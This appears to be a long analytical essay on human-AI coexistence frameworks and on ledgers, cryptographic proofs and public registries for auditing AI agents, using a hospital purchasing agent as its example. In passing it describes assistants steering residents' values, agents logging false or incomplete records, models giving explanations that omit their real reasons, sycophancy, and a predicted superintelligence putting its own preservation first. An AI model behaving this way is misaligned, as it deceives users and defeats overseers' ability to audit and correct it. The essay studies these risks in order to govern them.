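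The most serious difficulty is how to judge whether alignment has succeeded. If a test finds a gap between what an AI values and what people value, engineers could close it by correcting the AI, but the AI could also close it by changing the people. In a hypothetical town, residents let AI assistants choose their news, purchases and eventually friends. Over ten years, the assistants steer them towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. Complaints to the council fall, political quarrels stop, and 95% of residents tell a pollster that they are happy.

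The town meets the thin standard of the policy documents, because relations are peaceful and people report that they benefit. It fails Yan Ying's standard, because it has become uniform, like water seasoned with water. Whether it meets the standard of co-alignment is unclear. The residents have kept the final decision, and their values have changed alongside the machines', as Zeng and colleagues expect.

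One could defend co-alignment by arguing that people have always acquired values from others. Campaigners changed what most people thought about slavery, and a ban on such influence would have protected the old opinion. So the fact that the assistants changed people's minds is not enough reason to object to them. A better test is whether the residents would still accept the change if they learned how it came about, and could reverse it if they did not. The test is imperfect, because people whom an assistant has steered may approve of the steering too. Having some residents who had never used the assistants would help the others see what they might have been like without an assistant.

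### The argument from biology

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, argues that people should stop thinking of AI in terms of obedience, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and suggests mutualism as a better model. A system that obeys literally may be dangerous because instructions can be incomplete and people disagree about what they want. Different species can live together for a very long time if each gains from the other. People and AI systems also supply each other's needs, so their relationship could last too if both gained from it. People would get help with memory, prediction and physical work, while AI systems would get data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate.

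Chakraborty argues that the relationship between people and AI is similar in structure to biological mutualism, without claiming that AI is a species. Organisms in mutualistic relationships exploit their partners when they can, and the relationship often lasts because exploitation also harms the exploiter. Soybean plants, for example, house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and appear to restrict the oxygen of those that stop supplying it. For this reason, Chakraborty calls the proposal "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions would protect people by restricting AI systems that stop benefiting them.

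**Can an AI system benefit?** Biologists measure benefit by survival and reproduction, so a plant can benefit without feeling anything. By the same measure, an AI product would benefit from having more copies in use. But numbers are a poor guide to well-being. Farming has made chickens one of the most numerous birds on Earth, yet many of them live badly.

Chickens at least have a welfare that can be good or bad. If the hospital's agent has none, data and electricity benefit it only as petrol benefits a car. The software firm would get the gain, and the hospital and the firm would benefit each other as the parties to any good contract do. In biological terms, the program would be more like something the firm has made for trade than like the bacteria.

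Chakraborty leaves the moral status of AI open, and a defender could say that the argument needs only dependence, since the agent cannot run without maintenance whether or not it cares. That dependence gives people leverage over whoever wants the agent to keep running, which for now is the firm. If future systems did have welfare, mutual benefit would become literally possible and morally required, but the analogy gives no reason to think that they will.

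An AI product can succeed in the market without benefiting its users. In nature, a helpful partner can spread because helping brings it more offspring, but an AI product spreads when people buy it. Suppose one firm charges a hospital £40,000 a year for an agent that finds the best prices. A rival offers a free agent but takes commissions that add £70,000 a year to the hospital's supply bill. The hospital would lose £30,000 a year by choosing the rival. If it compares only the licence fees, it will choose the rival, and so will other hospitals that do the same. Patients may suffer from a bad catheter but have no say in which agent the hospital chooses.

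Products that flatter their users can also sell well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, within days of releasing it, because users noticed and complained. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Selection among products can therefore favour mutual benefit when the people harmed notice quickly and can switch to another product, but neither condition holds for a secret commission.

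### Conditional mutualism in equations

Chakraborty also turns the idea into a mathematical model. Each person and each AI system has three scores that change over time, for physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy. Each AI system has a fourth, for how freely it can develop.

The model next measures how well a person and an AI system suit each other. Each has a list of things it needs (*d*) and a list of things it supplies (*u*), and the compatibility of person *i* with AI system *j* is

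m = ½ [ match(dᵢ, uⱼ) + match(dⱼ, uᵢ) ]

The match, *m*, is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the proportions of two lists (their cosine similarity). The strength of the tie between the two parties is *m* multiplied by how much contact they have.

All the scores together determine how well society is doing:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

Here S stands for safety, U for mutual usefulness, R for reversibility, D for the freedom of AI to develop and C for conflict, while the Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty assumes that every score moves in whichever direction raises J fastest. If *x* stands for all the scores, this gives

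dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³, where A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Outside support (*b*) pushes the scores up, and the cubic term stops runaway growth. The matrix A combines self-limitation (Q), penalties on irreversible escalation (G) and conflict (K), which hold the scores back, and subtracts mutual benefit (M), which raises them. The weight on M should apparently be β, as in the formula for J, but the reasoning does not depend on this.

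The main result is that if A is "positive definite", society has exactly one resting point and reaches it from any starting point. Positive definite roughly means that restraint outweighs mutual reinforcement in every direction. A is positive definite whenever the smallest eigenvalue of Q + γG + λK exceeds δ times the largest eigenvalue of M. Eigenvalues measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in particular directions.

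In a simplified version without the cubic term, the hospital and its agent have one score each. Outside support adds 1 to each score per month, while each score loses twice its own level and gains the level of the other. Both scores settle at 1, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Without any mutual benefit, they would settle at 0.5. If the mutual benefit were more than twice as strong, the scores would keep raising each other without limit. If governance adds a further loss of twice each score's level, the arrangement becomes much harder to destabilise, but both scores settle at only 0.33.

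In this model, mutual benefit raises the level at which society settles but makes settling harder, while governance does the reverse. Conflict enters the stability condition in the same way as governance, so a society with more conflict meets the condition more easily. Stability here means only that the scores stop changing, so a stable arrangement can still make people miserable.

Chakraborty then simulated a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict.

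| Simulation | Coexistence index | AI domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

The ranking is plausible, but Chakraborty chose the equations and settings to represent these ideas, and says the simulations do not measure any real society. The study also tested 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a lasting state of little benefit. Domination occurred mostly when AI development started high.

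These three outcomes conflict with the stability result, in which every starting point leads to the same resting point. The simulated society must therefore fall outside the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not apply to it. The simulation is the more interesting of the two because it suggests that the order of events matters, and that governance may come too late if AI is already far ahead. But this finding also depends on the chosen equations, and anyone relying on it would first need evidence from real institutions.

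The contented town shows another weakness in the model. Its residents trust their assistants and rarely quarrel, so the town would score well on trust, legitimacy and conflict. Chakraborty would not approve of it, because the paper separately calls for "psychological integrity" and warns against systems that encourage dependence. But the equations have no variable for whether people's trust is deserved, so that requirement has to be added from outside the model.

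### Unequal partners

One objection to all these frameworks is that a relationship between very unequal parties tends to serve the stronger one, whatever the relationship is called. Zeng and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas. They reply that people can still shape AI, whereas gorillas had no chance to shape human beings. This is a good reason to act early, but it no longer applies once people have lost control. Zeng and colleagues admit that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* is more pessimistic and predicts that a superintelligence will put its own preservation first, without regard for human values. Symbiosis would then be a way for people to survive alongside beings they could not control.

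Biology suggests that partners can both do well despite great inequality in size or strength, as a fig tree and the much smaller insect that pollinates it do. The weaker partner is protected by the stronger one's need for it, or by its own ability to leave or retaliate. A superintelligence that could maintain its own machines would need people for very little, so Chakraborty's list of what AI gets from people would shrink.

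The same reasoning applies to firms today. Suppose it would cost the hospital £200,000 to replace its purchasing agent. The firm could then raise its charges or hidden commissions by almost that much in total before the hospital gained by leaving. If the hospital has also dismissed everyone who knew how to buy catheters, leaving would cost more and the firm could take more, even if the agent remained polite and accurate throughout.

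Chakraborty's measure of compatibility cannot detect this. It compares the proportions of what one side needs with the proportions of what the other supplies but ignores the amounts, so a partner that supplies a hundredth of what is needed can get a perfect match. It also averages the two directions. If the agent gets everything it needs and the hospital gets nothing, the score is 0.5, the same as if each side's needs were half matched. The simulations include a domination index, but it measures AI's advantage over people. The model does not represent firms as separate parties, so it cannot show one group of people using AI to take advantage of another.

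A defender could add firms to the model and measure amounts as well as proportions. Chakraborty's practical recommendations also address the problem, since they include reversible decisions, a right to challenge them, and oversight divided among several bodies. For a hospital, this might mean keeping two trained buyers on staff and a second supplier under contract. Other proposals, such as Incentivized Symbiosis, would write the terms into blockchain programs. But someone has to set the terms, and in all these arrangements the party that can leave most easily has the most influence over them.

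### Tools and thresholds

Some people would avoid the problem by keeping AI a tool. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people design and own robots and are wholly responsible for them, and that it is a mistake to build or describe them as companions with claims of their own. She was recommending servants that nobody could wrong, not defending slavery. UNESCO's recommendation similarly advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality and to keep responsibility with people and organisations.

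Chakraborty's case against obedience does not refute the tool view, because a good tool need not take instructions literally. The hospital could have an agent that asks what the manager meant, refuses an order that breaks a safety rule and stops when told to, without supposing that the agent gets anything in return. The tool view also makes it harder for a firm to blame its product. Its weakness is that it depends on developers continuing to build tools. If a company made a system that could suffer, it would be wrong to treat it as a tool merely because someone had decided in advance that it was one. For purchasing agents, the tool view seems the better guide.

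Even an AI system used only as a tool can gain more power than anyone meant to give it. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) offers a way to track this without deciding whether AI is a partner. It describes any arrangement along three dimensions: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how much the system does without human involvement), and accountability (who answers for the result). Each is a continuum, and the three can vary separately. For example, an agent that collects price quotes all night but cannot buy anything has high autonomy and little authority.

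Engin insists that moving towards the AI end is a choice and not progress, and that organisations often move back. She notes that several online platforms handed much of their moderation to AI, then restored human oversight after wrongful removals damaged trust, and that hospitals scaled back automatic sepsis warnings when staff grew tired of false alarms.

Movement is gradual, but Engin thinks that at certain points the old safeguards stop working and an organisation needs different ones. She calls these points trust thresholds and treats four as primary.

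| Threshold | What changes | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People check samples instead of everything | Staff stop reviewing every glove order |
| Process to outcome | People judge by results because they cannot follow the reasoning | A language model replaces a list of reordering rules |
| Information to authority | The system decides instead of advising | The agent places orders that it used to suggest |
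| Individual to collective | Several AI systems affect each other | The agent bargains with suppliers' agents |

Three secondary thresholds mark where direct supervision becomes indirect, where a system becomes visible enough to need the public's trust, and where routine decisions add up to a strategy. A hospital could easily miss the third. If its agent always chose the cheapest gloves, it might drive a local manufacturer out of business within a few years, even though nobody at the hospital had decided to depend on imports.

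The framework is more useful for asking questions than for measuring anything. Engin acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it over time in real organisations or developed reliable measures of its three dimensions. The accountability dimension also raises a problem from the earlier debate about trust. Engin presents accountability as running from human-dominant to AI-dominant, but if an AI system cannot answer for what it does, any accountability that shifts away from people is lost.

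AI agents can cause harm together even when each one acts sensibly. Suppose ten hospitals' agents each notice saline running low and order an extra month's supply as a precaution. Together, the orders empty the warehouses, and an eleventh hospital has to postpone operations. None of the ten hospitals would find a mistake by checking its own agent's orders. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to agree beforehand on who watches the total and who can tell the agents to stop.

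## What a ledger can show about an AI system

Anyone who wants to watch what ten hospitals' agents are ordering, or to check on a single agent, needs a record of what the agents did. The software firm could keep that record itself, but a hospital that suspects the firm of taking commissions will not want to rely on the firm's files. Some technologists therefore propose putting the record on a ledger, where nobody can secretly change it.

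### How a hash chain works

Ledgers depend on hash functions, which turn any data into a short fingerprint called a hash. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction for the American standards agency NIST, explains that even the smallest change to the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash depends on its data and that previous hash.

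Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose the hospital uses a toy version. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of the previous one multiplied by 7 plus the price of the order in pounds. The agent places three orders.

| Order | Price | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | £240 | 7 × 0 + 240 = 240 | 240 |
| Saline | £615 | 7 × 240 + 615 = 2,295 | 295 |
| Catheters | £980 | 7 × 295 + 980 = 3,045 | 045 |

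Suppose the software firm later changes the price of the gloves in the record to £190 to hide an overcharge. That entry's fingerprint should now be 190, which doesn't match the 240 stored in the saline entry. If the firm changes the 240 to 190 as well, the saline entry's fingerprint becomes 945 and no longer matches the one stored in the catheter entry. Correcting that one too changes the last fingerprint from 045 to 595. The firm therefore has to redo every later entry, and anyone who wrote down 045 at the time will know that something has changed.

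The toy version is easy to cheat, because the firm can add £50 to the gloves and take £350 off the saline without changing the last fingerprint, 045. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, a function that many blockchains use. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would need about 36 trillion years to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

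But a firm that holds the only copy of the log can rewrite all of it and recompute the fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. A ledger provides one by giving copies to many parties, so the firm would have to persuade most of them to accept its new version.

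### What an intact chain can hide

A chain can be intact even if an entry was false from the start. The agent might record that it bought the cheapest of three catheters when it had asked only one supplier for a price. The false entry gets a fingerprint like any other, and the ledger preserves it. Orders can also be missing from the ledger. If the agent buys £1,400 of gloves through a supplier's website and logs nothing, the other three entries still match. A bound notebook with numbered pages has the same limits, since a reader would notice a torn-out page but not a lie or an omission.

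*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting hashes of agents' records on a blockchain, and claims only that they can show that a record existed and has not changed. The hashes do not by themselves show who wrote the record, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the contents are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar system, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

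To find the missing order, the hospital needs a record that the agent does not write, such as its bank statement. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this method to an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each write a separate log, and an auditor compares the three. They agree on one email, but for another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked to confirm and the gateway delivered the message, while the server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the month to an approval. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained throughout, but this does not show that the server issued the missing approval.

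Zhao also accepts that no comparison can rule out an action that left no record. The bank statement would not show an order that the supplier never billed, such as one for free samples given in return for a later favour.

### The ETHOS proposal

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) offers the fullest plan for governing AI agents with ledgers. The plan is called ETHOS, short for Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System.

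Under ETHOS, the software firm would enter the hospital's purchasing agent in a global registry. The registry would assign it to one of four risk tiers, based on how independently it acts, how complex its decisions are, how well it adapts and how much effect it could have. ETHOS would ban agents in the worst tier, such as those for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, such as those that diagnose patients, would face strict oversight and audits, while workplace tools would need only disclosure to users and checks for privacy and bias. A purchasing agent could be classed as either high-risk or a workplace tool.

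Once the agent was in use, a ledger would record each decision, and oracles would report on its performance and its effects on society. Smart contracts would compare these reports with agreed benchmarks and could move the agent to another tier. Certifying bodies would issue certificates, for privacy safeguards for example, as non-transferable "soulbound" tokens, so the firm could not sell its certificate or move it to a worse product. If the agent broke a standard, a smart contract could revoke the certificate, freeze the agent or cancel the developer's credentials without waiting for an official.

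The hospital would file any complaint on a shared platform. Independent verifiers, chosen for their reputation, would check the agent's record, and a smart contract would carry out the decision, for example by paying compensation. Developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists and users would vote on the rules, and an expert's vote could count for more in her own field.

The main reason for this approach is distrust of central regulators. Chaffer and colleagues accept that a central body can offer clear accountability, but they worry that it concentrates power, may come under industry control and may exclude marginalised people. It is also a single point of failure. If the agency that approves AI purchasing agents hires most of its staff from the firms that sell them, a hospital has no other agency to turn to. Developers can also take advantage of countries with weaker rules. Because agents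 change after approval, a continuously updated record would help, and it would also give both sides of a dispute the same evidence.

These reasons support keeping records that no single body controls more than they support letting votes and automatic penalties do a regulator's work. The industry could capture a vote too, especially if it employs most of the experts whose votes count extra. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture*, point out that even a ledger whose members reach agreement automatically needs another layer of governance, in which people decide matters such as which version of the code to run. Automatic penalties can also do harm. If a false report froze the purchasing agent on a Friday night, the wards might run out of saline before anyone could appeal. ETHOS lets smart contracts pass a problem to people instead, and a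 sensible version would do so whenever a freeze could hurt patients.

Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their proposal, that some of its parts may not fit together, and that global agreement on ethical principles may be hard to reach. Disagreement about those principles would be a serious obstacle, because a smart contract cannot apply a standard until somebody has turned it into a calculation.

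### The oracle problem

ETHOS depends heavily on its oracles, which report outside facts to the smart contracts. If a contract pays a supplier when a shipment of gloves arrives, whoever reports the arrival effectively decides whether the supplier gets paid. This is known as the oracle problem. A false report does as much damage on a ledger as in an ordinary database, and may be harder to undo.

ETHOS would use several oracles, compare their sources and accept a report only if a majority of the people who check it agree. This works well if the sources err independently. If five oracles are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all five read the supplier's own delivery database, they will all be wrong whenever it is, so the majority will also be wrong 5% of the time.

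Some facts are also hard for any device to report. A barcode scanner can confirm that a box of catheters arrived, but only the nurses can say whether the catheters are easy to use. The ledger could record their opinions as ratings. In *Ethical Concerns and Opportunities in Binding Intelligent Systems and Blockchain Technology*, Calvaresi, Piguet and colleagues argue that a ledger can let people trace a rating to its source but cannot ensure that it is accurate. They cite research suggesting that people hesitate to give bad ratings when they are not anonymous. A permanent record with names attached might therefore make the nurses less honest.

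### Five claims about a "verified" agent

A firm that sells a "verified" agent could mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the record | A hash chain, with a copy or fingerprint outside the firm | The entries may have been false from the start |
| The record is complete | A match with records the agent does not write, such as bank statements | Some orders may have escaped both records |
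| The record is true | Inspections and reports from independent sources | The sources may share a mistake |
| The stated program ran | Attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof | The program may be a bad one |
| The program behaves well | Tests, results in use and people's judgement of what counts as good | The agent may meet a situation that nobody tested |

A tamper-proof record of an agent's actions would settle disputes about what the record contains, but the hospital and the firm could still disagree about whether it was complete or true. Disputes over the facts could therefore continue, although Chaffer and colleagues expect such a record to eliminate them.

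### Proof that the stated program ran

Suppose the hospital tested a large model, and the software firm later replaced it with a cheaper one. A log entry that still names the original model is only a claim by the firm. Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can provide better evidence of which model ran.

Attested hardware is a processor with a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program in that area and uses a secret key, which ultimately depends on the manufacturer, to sign a statement that this program is running. The hospital can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program it tested. Chaffer and colleagues would use such hardware to produce the records of what each agent did.

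The program usually runs only a little slower than normal, so the method is practical even for large models. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, including in 2025 with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. The software firm may well have that access, and it has a motive to cheat.

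A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a special chip. The firm publishes a commitment to its model, which identifies the model without revealing it. With each answer, the firm supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but that producing one is still the bottleneck.

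*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through a somewhat larger model, and an estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) would take about 18 days to prove at this rate. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since a language model can process a finished text in a single pass, but even the 13 minutes for one pass is a long wait for an agent that places orders in seconds.

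Some proofs are getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate for the outcome of a model's training that takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. It is fast because it covers one pass through the model, not every step of the training. The tests used synthetic inputs. Faster hardware should also help, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* warns that speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process by the same amount. If one step takes 60% of zkLLM's 388 seconds and a new chip does it ten times faster, the proof will still take about 179 seconds.

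Spot checks are another option. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the firm commits to all of the network's intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The hospital can check them in about 12 milliseconds. Each check covers only a small part of the computation, so the method relies partly on the risk of detection to deter cheating.

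All these methods show that a particular program ran, but that program could still favour a manufacturer who pays commissions. The favouritism might also lie in the instructions the firm gives the model. A proof can cover these instructions as part of the input, but a hospital that has never read them will learn only that the firm used the same ones as before.

A proof can establish more if people can express what they want as a calculation. The firm could prove that its agent never spent more than £5,000 in a day, or that the model got 970 of 1,000 test orders right, without revealing the model. Chaffer and colleagues hope to prove compliance with ethical standards this way. But someone still has to choose the test and the pass mark, and the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in situations the test left out.

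### What a "decision pathway" could contain

ETHOS would also record the "decision pathway" behind each decision an agent makes, which Chaffer and colleagues describe as the algorithms, parameters and logical reasoning involved. This is straightforward for a program that follows written rules. The log might show that the stock of gloves fell below 50 boxes, which triggered rule 12. A neural network turns its input into an answer through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, with no list of written rules to copy into the log.

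The log could hold the results of those calculations. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token, so the layer outputs alone for a 2,000-token text come to about 262 million numbers. A fingerprint of them would let an auditor confirm later that the numbers were genuine. But the numbers would not include a line such as "chose this brand because of the commission". Researchers can interpret some patterns in a network's calculations, but this takes expert effort and leaves a lot unexplained.

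The log could instead hold an explanation that the agent writes. People can read this, but a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. A ledger would preserve the explanation without making it more accurate.

The most useful record is probably one of the agent's inputs and outputs, including the firm's instructions, the stock figures, the suppliers the agent contacted, their offers and the final order. The purchasing manager could then see if the agent had contacted only one supplier. She could also rerun the decision with the brand names swapped to see whether the agent still favoured the same manufacturer. She would need the original inputs and the same version of the model for this, and could use hashes to confirm that she had the right ones.

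Some inputs are private. ETHOS would put the data behind each decision on the ledger, and Chaffer and colleagues give medical records as an example. Calvaresi and colleagues point out that EU law gives people a right to have some personal data erased, and that this seems almost impossible to guarantee on a ledger designed to keep everything. A common solution is to store the data elsewhere and put only its hash on the ledger. The log in *aiAuthZ* works similarly, so its operator can erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain. An auditor can still confirm that the agent made a decision, but can no longer examine the erased details.

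### The confidence machine

The guarantee that nobody has altered a ledger depends on the people who run it. De Filippi and colleagues therefore call blockchains "confidence machines" and reject the usual description of them as "trustless". The confidence comes from a predictable procedure. Between 2016 and 2020, for example, anyone who understood Bitcoin's rules could predict that the network would create 12.5 new coins about every ten minutes, whatever any central bank decided. De Filippi and colleagues attribute this confidence to mathematics, to rewards that make it profitable to follow the rules, and to the many copies of the ledger that let participants check each other.

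But users still have to trust the people who run the network not to collude against them. In September 2019, the three largest groups of Bitcoin "miners", who add new entries to the ledger, controlled nearly half of the network's computing power. When a software mismatch split Bitcoin's ledger in two in 2013, the largest groups agreed to abandon one version, which solved the problem but also showed that a few operators could decide which record counted. De Filippi and colleagues add that users depend on the developers who control changes to the code, on other holders of the currency and on regulators. Dylan Yaga, a co-author of the NIST introduction, likewise says in Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain* that users do need trust, "just not a trusted third party, like a bank".

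A sequel, *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025), argues that such technologies move the problem of trust without removing it. A ledger's guarantees fail if a group gains control of more than 51% of the network. Even when the network is sound, the applications people use to reach it may be faulty or deceptive. The software firm's dashboard, for instance, could show a green tick beside an order not on the ledger. A ledger's rules may also fail to cover a new situation, and smart contracts have no general duty to fall back on. Company law, by contrast, requires directors to act with loyalty and care even when nobody foresaw the problem, and a court can decide afterwards whether they did.

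Moving trust can still be worthwhile, because a hospital and a supplier that distrust each other may both trust 20 unrelated operators not to collude. But their confidence in the record should not extend to the agent, since a perfectly run ledger can accurately record an agent buying bad catheters.

### An ordinary log with an auditor

A hospital can get much of what a ledger offers without one. The software firm could keep an ordinary hash-chained log, sign the entries and send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night. If the firm later changed an old order, the chain would no longer match the auditor's fingerprint. The firm could still change that day's orders before sending the fingerprint, but a ledger would leave the same gap if the firm posted to it only once a day.

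Who holds the fingerprints matters more than the technology used. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that a log the operator controls still requires people to trust the operator. The auditor or the hospital could solve this by keeping the fingerprints itself. Another option is a public log like Certificate Transparency, which lets anyone audit websites' security certificates without a blockchain.

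An auditor might lose the fingerprints, go out of business or side with the firm that pays it. With a ledger, the firm would have to corrupt many record-keepers instead of one. But Lo and colleagues consider decentralised systems harder to manage than centralised ones, and mistakes are harder to fix. Calvaresi and colleagues note that a company can usually reverse a bad software update, but smart contracts are hard to change and the organisations that share them may be slow to agree on a replacement.

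The auditor's log is the better choice for one hospital and one software firm. A ledger makes more sense when many hospitals and suppliers, perhaps in several countries, need a common record and cannot agree on who should keep it. They would probably use a private ledger, to which only approved members can add entries. De Filippi and colleagues leave private ledgers out of their argument because the organisations that maintain them are too dominant for the ledgers to count as trustless. The ten hospitals that emptied the saline warehouses might want a private ledger to track their combined orders, but a regulator they all accepted could keep the log more simply.

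## A test case: public registries of AI agents

A private ledger or a regulator's log suits hospitals and suppliers that already know each other. In a shortage, though, the hospital's agent might have to buy saline from a supplier nobody there has heard of. ERC-8004, a technical standard titled "Trustless Agents", sets up public registries for dealings between strangers. The registries have run on Ethereum, a blockchain that supports smart contracts, since 29 January 2026, so researchers can now study how people use them.

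The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), proposed that agents should be able to find and choose each other across organisations "without pre‑existing trust". Checks would become stricter as the stakes rose, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. According to Singh (2026), the people who wrote the standard work at the Ethereum Foundation, Google, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet.

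### What the registries store

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that records who owns the agent. The token points to a registration file, which is usually stored elsewhere. The file describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it. Anyone can register an agent for a small network fee, and the owner can later sell the token or give it away.

The reputation registry stores ratings, each a number with up to two tags that name what it measures, such as quality or uptime. The reviewer can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Any wallet (an account on the ledger) can rate any agent, except wallets that the registry lists as the agent's owner or operators. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, which then stays visible but no longer counts. Anybody can reply to a rating, for instance to show that the supplier gave a refund.

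The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner asks a particular validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator records a result from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the computation with its own money at stake, or check a zero-knowledge proof or a statement from attested hardware.

The rules for ratings have become looser. An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The registry studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had neither rule. Advance authorisation would have stopped a rival from posting bad ratings of a supplier it had never dealt with, but the designers acknowledged that a supplier could still authorise fake customers of its own.

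### One order, from search to rating

Suppose the hospital needs 500 bags of saline. Its agent searches the identity registry, finds a supplier's agent and reads that agent's registration file. It then looks up the supplier's average score under the tag "quality" in the reputation registry.

The registry requires the hospital's agent to name the reviewers whose ratings should count, because an average over everyone is easy to fake. A hospital new to the registry may not know any reviewers. Its agent could fetch the list of everyone who has rated the supplier and submit all of it, but this would produce the same easily faked average that the rule is meant to avoid.

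Suppose the average is 94 and the two agents agree on a price. They might use x402, a payment method for programs. The supplier's server answers the order with a demand for payment, the hospital's agent sends back a signed authorisation, and a go-between submits it to a ledger. The registry standard doesn't cover payments or whether the agent is allowed to spend the money. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer who had built on the registry described one lesson as "Identity ≠ authorization". That developer's product checks spending limits in a separate program that the agent cannot bypass.

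When the saline arrives, the hospital's agent posts a rating of 95 for quality, with a link to the payment record. Another buyer's agent can include that rating in its average.

### Who registered, and who got rated

Xiong and colleagues released their study in June 2026 and revised it in October. They collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The dataset contains 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

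| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

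Only about 12,000 of the agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service. Xiong and colleagues counted services that the files declared, so the share with a working service may be lower, although their abstract calls the services "live". More than half of Ethereum's agents had no file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but about 49,000 agents, nearly all on that network, shared a single description, which advertised an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent".

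Two smaller datasets cover only Ethereum and show similar results. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours of the launch. When Liu later checked ownership, just 394 wallets held all of them. Of these agents, 2,144 had a link to a file, but only 72 of the links led to a file Liu could read. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum post by OB-David, reports that about 95% of Ethereum's roughly 34,000 agents had never received a rating by 9 June, and that agents rarely rated other agents.

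### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average score must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and conclude that the registry meets none of them.

**The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** Reviewers choose their own tags and units. On Base, 732 ratings recorded revenue, with values up to 4,971. Even under a single tag, "review" on Ethereum, some people apparently rated out of 5 and others out of 100, so a supplier rated 4 out of 5 and 86 out of 100 would get a poor average of 45. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs a website for browsing the registry, combines ratings under five common tags, such as quality and speed. A rating under a reviewer's own tag cannot be combined with anyone else's until others use that tag.

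**A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score very far.** The registry calculates a plain average and hardly limits the numbers that go into it. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can bring the average to any target *t*, provided its value is

v = (n + 1)t − nm

A supplier with nine ratings that average 60 could raise its average to 90 with a single rating of 360, since 10 × 90 − 9 × 60 = 360. A rival could likewise lower the supplier's average with a single very low rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

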